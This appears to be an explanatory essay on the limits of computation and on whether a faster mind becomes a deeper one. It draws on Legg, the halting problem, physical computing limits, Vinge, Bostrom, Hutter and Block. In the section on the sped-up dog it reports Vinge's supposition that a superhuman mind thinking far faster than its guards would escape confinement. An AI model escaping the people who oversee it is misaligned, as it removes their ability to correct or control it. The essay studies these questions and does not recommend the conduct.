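Studies that only compare the lengths of right and wrong answers are weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones. But *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder questions, where they are also more often wrong. The difficulty of the questions could therefore explain both the longer answers and the mistakes.

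### Choosing between fast and slow

Companies now sell AI models with adjustable thinking time. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that every leading model reasons before it answers, and that users or the system itself can often decide how much it reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 scores higher on mathematics, programming and science when it has a larger thinking budget. GPT-5 sends simple requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model.

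Even a small model can gain a lot from thinking before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scores 41.7 on graduate-level science questions without thinking and 55.9 with it. At four bits per parameter, a model of this size could generate up to 11,000 tokens a second on Rubin, so 10,000 tokens of thinking would take about a second. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need at least a minute and a half to generate as many.

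Special chips can make small models faster still. The American company Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps its memory beside its circuits. The 2024 version can read that memory almost a thousand times as fast as Rubin reads its own, but it holds only 44 gigabytes, less than a sixth as much. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, it offered the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 1,800 tokens a second and the 70-billion-parameter version at 450. According to Meta, the smaller version scored 51.9 percent on MATH and the larger one 68, so the smaller one was four times as fast but scored 16 points lower. Both models are old now, but the comparison is clear because they belong to the same family and ran on the same kind of chip.

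A user could use the extra speed to make several attempts at each question, which might recover many of the lost points in mathematics. If a question depends on a fact the smaller model never stored, the extra speed would only produce the wrong answer sooner. Any system that chooses between a fast and a slow model therefore has to judge what a question needs before either model answers it. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as a problem of when to stop, in which a model should continue only while the expected improvement outweighs the added computing and delay. A model that misjudges its chances of success wastes computing on easy questions and stops too soon on hard ones.

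## Problems that defeat any fixed mind

Choosing well between a fast model and a slow one does not help when neither can answer the question. For every fixed agent that works by following a program, there are questions it cannot answer, and the proof takes only a few lines. People often confuse this result with the much stronger claim that a single problem defeats every agent.

### Two claims that differ in order

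The claim that every agent has some problem it cannot solve is weaker than the claim that there is some problem no agent can solve. The weaker claim could be true even if every problem had an agent that could solve it. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

If only the weaker claim is true, someone stuck on a problem should look for a different mind, perhaps one only slightly larger, but looking is pointless if the stronger claim is true of that problem.

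### A predictor that is always wrong

The simplest proof of the weaker claim uses prediction. Suppose bits, each a 0 or a 1, appear one at a time, and a predictor must forecast each bit from the ones before it. The predictor can be any program that always produces a forecast, and it has unlimited time and memory.

Now write a second program that contains a copy of the predictor. It runs the copy, writes down the opposite of the forecast, runs the copy again on the bits written so far, and continues in this way forever. If p(x₁ … xₙ) is the forecast after n bits, the next bit is

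xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁ … xₙ)

The predictor is wrong about every bit of this *contrary sequence*. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) contains the proof.

A contrary sequence can be very simple. One predictor forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Its contrary sequence, 101010…, just alternates between 1 and 0. Another predictor forecasts the bit from two places earlier, or 0 when there isn't one. It gets 101010… right from the second bit on, but its own contrary sequence is 11001100…, which is almost as simple.

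For any predictor, a slightly longer program can forecast the contrary sequence perfectly by running the predictor and reversing each answer. That program has a contrary sequence too, so the proof constructs a problem for each predictor, not a single problem that defeats them all.

The proof holds at any speed, because a predictor run a million times faster makes the same forecasts and so fails on the same sequence. Random guessing doesn't help much either. Legg explains that the second program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to forecast and write that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

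The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that a generalised version also defeats the best-known candidate for a universal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It learns any sequence that a program can generate, but no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg compares the result to the basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

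### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg proved that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. If such a predictor failed only on very complicated sequences, it might still be good enough.

He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least

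n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor. The proof uses the contrary sequence, whose program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions for reversing its forecasts. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were below n − c, the contrary sequence would be among those it has to learn, but it gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

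A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always forecasts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that learns *all* the sequences up to some high complexity.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It stores a count of the programs of length n or less that produce bits forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the first one that matches the bits it has seen. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. The count is hard to find because no general method can calculate it.

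Mathematicians also cannot always recognise such a predictor when they have one. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove, within that system, that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less. Legg estimated that this value is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He concluded that, beyond some point, developing very general predictors must rely mainly on experiment.

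With unlimited time, however, a predictor can be surprisingly simple. Legg described a small one that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit of the first program whose output matches those bits. It learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After 100 bits, a forecast can take 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, a running time on the scale of those in Williams's theorem. With this much time, a predictor needs to be complex only for sequences that are extremely slow to produce.

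A predictor with limited time has no such protection. The sequence that contradicts each of its forecasts takes hardly longer to produce than the forecasts themselves. Legg noted that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory.

### More time, more solvable problems

A contrary sequence defeats one predictor at a time, but the *time hierarchy theorem* shows that some single problems defeat every program within a given time limit and can be solved within a larger one. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) proved the first version, in which the larger limit has to grow faster than the square of the smaller one. Later versions need a much smaller difference and show, for example, that some problems take more than n² steps but no more than n³, where n is the length of the input.

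One such problem is to decide whether a program whose text is n symbols long answers "yes" within n^2.5 steps when it receives its own text as input. You could do this by running the program for n^2.5 steps. Counting the steps adds a little work, but on an ordinary computer the total stays below n³ for long texts.

Suppose some program F could always decide this within n² steps. Then we could write a program D that runs F on any text it receives and gives the opposite answer. D takes barely longer than F, so it finishes within n^2.5 steps if its text is long enough, and we can make the text long enough by padding it with useless symbols.

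Now give D its own text. If F predicts that D will answer "yes" in time, D answers "no". If F predicts that it won't, D answers "yes" in time. F is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

This goes further than the contrary sequence in two ways. A single problem defeats every program that finishes within n² steps, whatever its method or length, and a program with more time can solve that problem. By contrast, nobody has proved that the NP-complete problems need extra time.

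The same argument works for larger limits, so no time limit is large enough for every solvable problem. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that making a machine's parts any fixed number of times faster doesn't change which growth rates it can achieve. A machine a million times faster can handle larger inputs before it runs out of time, but once n passes a million, it takes longer to run n³ steps than the original machine takes to run n².

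More time doesn't always make more problems solvable, though. In the 1960s and 1970s, theorists constructed unusual time limits that can be raised enormously without making any new problem solvable. These limits are very hard to calculate, and the exception doesn't affect ordinary ones such as n² or 2ⁿ.

### The halting problem

The standard example of the stronger claim is the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and its input, whether the program will ever finish. The problem is hard because it sets no time limit. *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, a lecture by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, points out that you can easily find out whether a program finishes within a year by running it for a year. But if it is still running after a year, or after a thousand years, you still don't know whether it will stop later.

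The proof uses the same argument as the time hierarchy theorem, but without a time limit. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers "finishes" and stops if H answers "never finishes". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H answers that it won't, so H can't always be right.

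*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) describes a more complicated history than the usual account, which credits the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis later introduced the name "halting problem".

A program that solved the halting problem would be extremely useful. For instance, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. One could write a second program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first counterexample. The conjecture is true if this second program never stops, which the first could determine.

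In that example, the question about the one program has a correct answer, and either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives it. For any finite list of programs, a larger program could store the right answers. The halting problem is unsolvable only because it includes infinitely many questions. Each candidate for H fails on a question of its own, and the problem includes all of those questions, so no candidate solves it.

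The claim that no agent can solve the halting problem also needs an assumption. The proof covers everything a computer program can do, and extending it to every possible method requires the *Church–Turing thesis*, as *Quantum Computation* notes. According to this thesis, a computer could follow any step-by-step method that anyone could follow. In his *Paul Bernays Lectures*, Scott Aaronson treated the thesis as a claim about physics that experiments could in principle refute, and defended it against proposals for stronger machines that use black holes or loops in time. If a human brain obeys physical laws that a computer could simulate, people can't solve the halting problem either.

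Even a machine that broke the thesis could not solve every problem. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, point out that the argument shows only that no type of machine can solve the halting problem for its own type. A stronger type could decide without contradiction which ordinary programs finish, because D would be an ordinary program and the stronger machine would not. But it could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so only the weaker claim holds across types of machine.

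### A problem with no best method

OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. But some solvable problems have no best growth rate, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For one such problem, whenever a program solves it in f(n) steps, another solves it in about log f(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes about a thousand, and a third speeds up the second in the same way.

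This can continue forever only because every program for the problem is extremely slow on large inputs. The number of steps grows like a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, with about n levels. Each improvement removes one level, but however many you remove, the tower still has many levels left on larger inputs.

Blum constructed the problem by going through a list of all programs and choosing answers that contradict any program that runs too quickly. A solver has to repeat this process, and the programs near the top of the list take by far the longest to check. If the solver has already stored what happens to those programs, it can skip them. A longer table of these results makes the solver faster, so stored knowledge replaces an enormous amount of computing time. However, no general method can fill in the table, because a program not yet contradicted might still be contradicted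 later.

On this problem, any agent with a fixed method eventually falls exponentially far behind an agent with a better one. Speeding up the first agent by any constant factor only delays this.

### How much computing physics allows

The theorems so far hold even for a machine that could compute forever. Physics also limits how many steps any real machine can take.

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, estimated the limit from two well-known laws. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the total energy in a machine of mass m. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring energy more finely takes longer. Together they imply that a machine can process at most about

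mc²/h

bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. That is less than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, offered this only as a conjecture. He calculated that a computer as massive as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits.

He gave a search through 2³⁰⁰ possibilities as an example of a task beyond this limit. By his own figures, the example is slightly too small. At one bit per possibility, the Earth-sized computer would finish that search within the time allowed and would first fail at 2³⁰⁹. But he was right about the main point, that "sheer speed" would not overcome exponential growth.

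The physicist Seth Lloyd later used a more precise theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This is four times Bremermann's rate. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer.

Using more parts does not raise this limit. If a machine at the limit divides its energy evenly among a thousand gates, each gate works a thousand times more slowly than a single gate with all the energy, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

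Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to everything within the observable universe. The number of operations that all its matter can have performed since the Big Bang is roughly

(t/t_P)² ≈ 10¹²⁰

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The matter could also store about 10⁹⁰ bits.

Suppose the universe had used all of its roughly 10¹²⁰ operations on a single exhaustive search of 2ⁿ cases, with one operation per case. The search would succeed for n = 398, which needs about 6.5 × 10¹¹⁹ operations, but fail from n = 399, which needs about 1.3 × 10¹²⁰. Lloyd ignored factors of about ten, but ten times as many operations would only move the first failure to n = 402.

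For comparison, Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers had performed no more than 10³¹ operations in the two years before he wrote, around 2001. That is enough for n = 102. Using the whole observable universe over its entire history would raise n by only 296.

### Trying another method

A problem that one method can't solve may be solvable by another, and this objection is right about the figure of 399. Physics limits the number of steps, which limits n to 399 only if every case has to be tried one by one. If the number of steps grew as 1.1ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough for n = 2,899. Even for a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer needs only about 2^(n/2) steps, which would raise the limit to nearly 800. Satisfiability solvers can handle much larger n when the formulas have the right kind of structure.

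The objection fails against the time hierarchy theorem and the halting problem, because their proofs cover every program. But a theorem about growth rates may not rule out anything at the problem sizes people care about. For any finite set of questions, a machine could look up the answers in a stored table almost instantly. To show that a finite problem is hard, we therefore have to count the machine's parts as well as its steps.

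In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer consider statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "Every non-empty set has a largest member." Logicians have known since about 1960 how to decide whether any such statement is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in the 1970s that a circuit of logic gates that is right about every statement of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe.

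The bound also applies to a machine that has fewer gates and reuses them. A machine with P gates that runs for t clock ticks can do no more than a circuit with P × t gates, so P × t must exceed 10¹²⁵. No clever method can avoid this, because the proof covers every possible circuit, including one that stores a table of answers. Allowing errors helps very little, since the same bound applies at 614 symbols to a circuit that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time.

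### Tailor-made problems

The contrary sequence and the program D are built only to defeat a particular opponent, so perhaps nothing like them arises in practice. This is a good reason not to read the theorems as a forecast of how often minds will fail. We have no reason to expect a natural process to copy a predictor and reverse its forecasts. The sequences that defeat Legg's patient predictor also take so long to produce that nobody is likely to encounter one.

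But people do have reasons to build such problems. A computer virus writer can buy a copy of a virus scanner, run it on each new virus and release only those it misses. If the scanner never changes, the writer can keep doing this. The contrary-sequence theorem is therefore most relevant to an agent whose opponents can copy it or observe it closely, and mostly irrelevant to one that forecasts the weather.

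The time hierarchy theorem also has consequences for problems that nobody designed to be hard. Stockmeyer and Meyer, for example, used a logic problem that other logicians had already studied. In 1972 they had shown how to prove that such problems are hard by translating other problems into them. If a computer can quickly translate every problem solvable in exponential time into statements of a certain logic, then deciding those statements must be at least as hard as the hardest of those problems. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some of those problems need exponential time. Researchers later used this approach for many problems in logic, algebra and game theory.

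These results still concern the worst cases. A circuit that handles all statements of 610 symbols has to be enormous, but many individual statements of that length are easy, and a logician may never need a hard one. For natural problems, the results therefore show that some cases are hard, but not how common those cases are.

### What "fixed" assumes

People are not fixed agents in the strict sense, because they write notes, build tools and train successors who know more than they did.

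An agent with enough paper for notes can overcome the limits that depend on a small memory. But Legg's predictors and the H of the halting problem already have unlimited memory, so notes make no difference to those theorems. A tool that only makes an agent faster lets it get further before a deadline but doesn't change the growth rates it can achieve.

A contrary program can still defeat a predictor that designs its own successors, if the predictor works out each one from only its own program and the bits it has seen. Suppose the predictor replaces itself with a better version every year. The original program determines all the later versions, so the whole series counts as one program in the proof. The contrary program can copy the original, simulate each replacement in turn and reverse every forecast the series makes.

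New information from outside is different, because the agent's original program doesn't contain it. A contrary program has to reproduce that information too, so it may need to be much more complex than the original agent. The theorem then holds only in a weaker form. At each moment, some sequence defeats the agent in its current state, but no single sequence need defeat it forever. For example, the majority predictor loses to 101010…, but someone who notices this can give it a rule for alternating bits.

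The halting problem also remains unsolvable for an agent that grows in this way, provided that a computer could in principle simulate both the agent and everything it learns from. The limits from physics apply to any real agent however often it redesigns itself, and they bear on the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's question of whether intelligence has an upper bound. A machine that tests a billion combinations a second can open a safe with 41 switches in an hour. If it weighs a kilogram and still has to test the combinations one by one, no redesign within Lloyd's limit will let it open a safe with more than 180 switches in an hour.

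## Whether a faster mind becomes a deeper one

An agent that takes in new information can escape some of the limits on a fixed agent, but people disagree about how much deeper an agent would become if it kept the same design and only ran faster. In 1993 Vernor Vinge imagined a dog whose brain works far faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

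### The sped-up dog

Vinge used the dog to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind of human quality that runs much faster than ours. *Strong superhumanity* would involve more than extra speed, though he found it hard to say what. He had little doubt that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would find a way out, with a year to plan for every 32 seconds that passed outside. But he also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, a few weeks is tens of thousands of years of thinking, and the dog's thousand years would take less than nine hours.

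In a mailing-list post four years later, *Genius dogs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) raised the similar question of whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that we have to separate *qualitative intelligence*, the ability to find good solutions to problems, from *quantitative intelligence*, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He wrote that a speed-up raises only the quantitative kind, so a dog copied into a computer "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

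This is close to Thorndike's distinction between altitude and speed, and it also assumes plenty of time. Under a deadline, a faster mind can also find better solutions, as a faster chess program does by looking further ahead in the same three minutes.

### An argument in three premises

The view that speed would never give the dog human insight rests on three premises:

1. Speeding up a mind leaves its method and capacity unchanged.
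2. Method and capacity determine what a mind can ever find out, however long it runs.
3. Some human insights lie outside what a dog's method and capacity allow.

The conclusion follows if all three are true.

Speed leaves capacity unchanged only if everything in the brain speeds up equally. Timothy Salthouse thought that quick people gain by outpacing their own forgetting. But if a dog's whole brain runs a thousand times faster, its memories also fade a thousand times faster, so it forgets just as much between one step and the next. It would gain capacity only if its thinking sped up and its forgetting did not. (A drug such as nicotine need not affect both equally, so it is a poor test of Vinge's question.)

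It is less clear that method and capacity settle what a mind can ever find out. The physicist David Deutsch gives an example suggesting that they do in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. He says a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. Extra speed would only let it shake more often. Deutsch probably underrates dogs, which can learn to walk around a fence to reach food on the other side. Even Portia spiders take routes that lead away from their prey. But an animal that only ever moves closer to its goal will stay stuck behind some fences forever. If it sometimes moves at random, it will eventually get around them, and sooner if it is faster.

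A dog can learn, so it is not a fixed agent. A border collie named Chaser, for example, learned the names of more than a thousand toys. For an agent that learns, the premise has to be about how it learns and how much it can store, including outside its head. People can write down what they cannot remember, but a dog would first have to invent something like writing, and practice at learning names may not lead to that.

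The evidence that some human insights are beyond a dog comes mostly from comparing species. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that chimpanzees and dolphins fall far short of many human abilities even after intensive training, while people in small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands have them. He thinks raw computing power can't explain the difference, because elephants and whales probably have more of it than we do. The elephant is a doubtful example, because although its brain has about three times as many neurons as ours, nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

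Bostrom's evidence from people is better. People born with amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, though they perform normally in most other ways, so general ability does not make up for whatever circuit they lack.

Nobody has observed an animal for a thousand years, so these comparisons show only what animals fail to learn in a lifetime. Hal Finney (1997) suggested testing people instead, by giving an average person hard intelligence-test questions and unlimited time. He expected that no amount of thinking would lead such a person to general relativity. Untimed power tests resemble his experiment, and many people fail the last questions, but those tests last hours at most.

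The comparison is also a little unfair to the dog, because Einstein drew on centuries of mathematics and physics. Bostrom notes that even an isolated tribe may use language and tools that a much larger population developed. A person who grew up without any of this might also achieve little in a thousand years.

### The universality objection

With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Deutsch told Patel that our brains can therefore run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that we can extend both with the same technology any faster mind would use. If he is right, we can in principle understand anything that any other mind can.

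The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

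That last step is weak, because quantum theory can be explained, though not to chimpanzees. Deutsch believes that humans, unlike other animals, have crossed a threshold and can explain anything that has an explanation. But as one participant in the discussion observes, we can't think of whatever humans are unable to think of, so our past successes can't establish that Deutsch is right.

In his original post, Bostrom took universality much further by imagining twenty poodles trained to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of a paw as the output. Copies of their brains would then run on an enormous computer and follow instructions written on a virtual tape, so they could run a program for superintelligence if they were given one. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the system would accept whichever output most of them gave. If each dog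 is wrong one time in 20, independently of the others, at least half of them are wrong only about once in 90 million steps.

### Who finds the program

Finney objected that Bostrom had assumed a program for superintelligence already existed. Anyone with such a program could run it on an ordinary computer, Finney argued, and the interesting question is how hard it is to create one. In another reply, Yudkowsky (1997) added that the program would be the intelligent thing, whether a dog, a person or a computer carried out its steps.

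In a follow-up post, Bostrom (1997) agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent. But he guessed that a suitable program, though far too inefficient to use, might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon.

A short program can search for a proof of a mathematical theorem by listing every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a valid proof. It will eventually find any proof that a mathematician could find from the same axioms, so we can't conclude that a problem is beyond a mind just because the mind's method is simple.

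Searching every string for a proof takes too long. With 50 symbols, there are 50ⁿ strings of length n. If the observable universe had spent all its roughly 10¹²⁰ operations on this search, at one per string, it would have covered proofs of up to 70 symbols. The universality objection is correct about what minds could do with unlimited time and paper, but it has almost no bearing on reach, which is always defined for a stated time. Bostrom later made a similar point about people. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, but presumably could not develop general relativity independently.

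Carrying out steps may not amount to understanding them. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* thinks they could probably compute a certain enormous number with an endless notebook, but doubts that this would help them understand the result. Another suggests that a kindergarten child could learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols without knowing what they were for. If the child forgot a rule, he could not work it out again and might not notice that it was missing. Understanding makes a practical difference because someone who understands a method can repair and adapt it.

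Deutsch thinks minds also differ in their software, meaning what they have learned and how they think, so he does not claim that the ability to run programs is enough. Patel asked him whether people with the lowest literacy scores, who make up more than a fifth of Americans, could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that in a group that large, the obstacle must be software. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which is easier to explain if brains differ in hardware. Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has measured might lead parents to treat such twins alike, but he could not say which trait.

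Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind if somebody changed its connections neuron by neuron. In that case, a dog may also be held back mainly by its program, and running faster wouldn't change that program. So if Deutsch is right, his argument counts against strong superhumanity, but it doesn't show that speeding up Vinge's dog would deepen its mind.

### Three forms of superintelligence

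In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, like Vinge's weak superhumanity. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and would experience a teacup's one-metre fall as lasting 75 minutes. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

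Bostrom compares the *direct reach* of speed, collective and quality superintelligence, meaning what each can do itself. Speed is best for long chains of steps, and a collective is best for jobs that split into parts or need many kinds of skill. Quality might solve problems that neither of the others could solve in practice, especially problems with many interdependent parts and no way to check one step at a time. For example, Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Like Thorndike's claim that altitude, the difficulty of the tasks a mind can do, is irreplaceable, this view rests mostly on common sense.

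*Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective, because it can do each member's share of the work in turn without having to communicate. This is right about the number of steps but leaves out memory. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth with a million times the Earth's population, or about seven quadrillion people. Together they could know far more than one person could remember, however fast that person thought.

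Extra people may add less than MegaEarth suggests, though. A commenter on the post measured scientific output using four lists of important advances. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and the commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If so, the fall reflects the difficulty of the remaining problems more than how well large groups think.

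### What it takes to build a better mind

A mind's *indirect reach* includes whatever it could do by first building a better mind. Bostrom argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. He includes present-day humanity, provided we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. His claim must depend on some minimum ability, because if it also covered dogs, the answer to Vinge's question would be yes, given enough time.

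Turing suggested how there could be such a minimum by comparing minds to piles of uranium. In a pile below a critical size, each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average, so the reaction dies out. Above that size, the reaction grows. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. A few were "supercritical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely subcritical.

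Suppose that each idea leads to r more on average. If r is less than 1, a single idea from outside eventually produces a total, counting itself, of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas. That is two ideas if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Speed does not appear in the formula, so a faster subcritical mind has its ten ideas sooner and then waits for another from outside. If r is more than 1, each round of ideas is larger than the last on average, and speed determines how quickly the rounds follow each other. With r at 1.1, the hundredth round has nearly 14,000 times as many ideas as the first idea it came from.

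Nobody has measured r, and counting ideas ignores how good they are. But the formula shows how a modest difference in ability could determine whether extra time helps much. It also suggests why writing and conversation matter. People who are subcritical alone may be supercritical together, because each can build on the others' ideas.

Building a better mind also requires skills that speed alone doesn't provide. The builder has to imagine a machine that doesn't exist yet, divide the work into stages, and keep to the plan when a stage fails. According to Bostrom, other animals lack complex language, make only rudimentary tools at best, and are severely limited in long-term planning and abstract reasoning.

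Natural selection has no such skills either, yet it produced human minds. Vinge notes that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Given millions of simulated years, populations of dogs that bred and died might still produce something with human insight, though nothing guarantees it. But selection would be redesigning their brains, so this would not be a case of one mind running faster.

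### Speeding up the world as well

Vinge's question doesn't specify whether the dog's surroundings speed up too. Hutter (2012) considers the possibilities in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and notes that if an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. A dog in a simulated world running a thousand times faster would live a thousand ordinary dog years, and only someone outside would notice that they took one year.

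If an agent speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each event but gets less information for each thought. A dog whose mind ran a thousand times faster would have the equivalent of a thousand years to think about one year of walks, meals and smells. A ball in the air for two seconds would seem to hang there for 33 minutes. Hutter expects the extra thought to improve an agent's decisions, but probably only up to a point, because a limited amount of information can support only so many conclusions. It is hard to see how a dog could make good use of a thousand years of thought, though a physicist could do so between experiments.

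Speeding up only the environment has the opposite effect. If someone's slow colleagues answered sooner, that person would get more done and make better-informed decisions, but would have less time to think about each one.

Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and a computer can check every possible game in well under a second. After that, more speed can't improve its play. Searching every line of play to the end would also give perfect play in chess, but that would take any real computer far too long, so extra speed still helps.

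Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence: "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs." Yet he concludes that the two are hard to separate clearly, because many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, methods that give better answers the longer they run. On well-defined search and planning problems, some of these eventually reach the best possible answer. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they level off below it, as small AI models often do when they think for longer.

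A chess program's performance keeps improving for a long time as it is given more time to think. An animal that keeps pushing against the same fence gets no better with more time. Vinge's question is how the dog's performance would change over a thousand years of thinking. Comparisons between species suggest that it would level off early on human problems, but they cover only the first few years.

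### The lookup-table mind

A machine can also answer quickly and well without reasoning if somebody else has done the reasoning in advance. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are always sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever reply is the work of a programmer. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

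The machine needs an impossible amount of storage. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. If the programmers stored only one reply to each possible remark, only the questioner's 50 sentences would vary, and about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies would be enough. But the matter in the observable universe can store only about 10⁹⁰ bits, so the table would run out of room at the sixth reply.

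Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what intelligence is. This is a fair defence, but the table's size matters when we ask how far capacity can replace method. Each further question multiplies the storage needed by 10¹⁵, whereas a person needs hardly any more memory to answer one more.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that we can tell what the machine lacks from its linguistic behaviour, without looking inside it. One limit is that it has no replies left when the hour ends. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. But a person who gets an unexpected question after an hour can start working on it, while the machine can do nothing until somebody extends the table.
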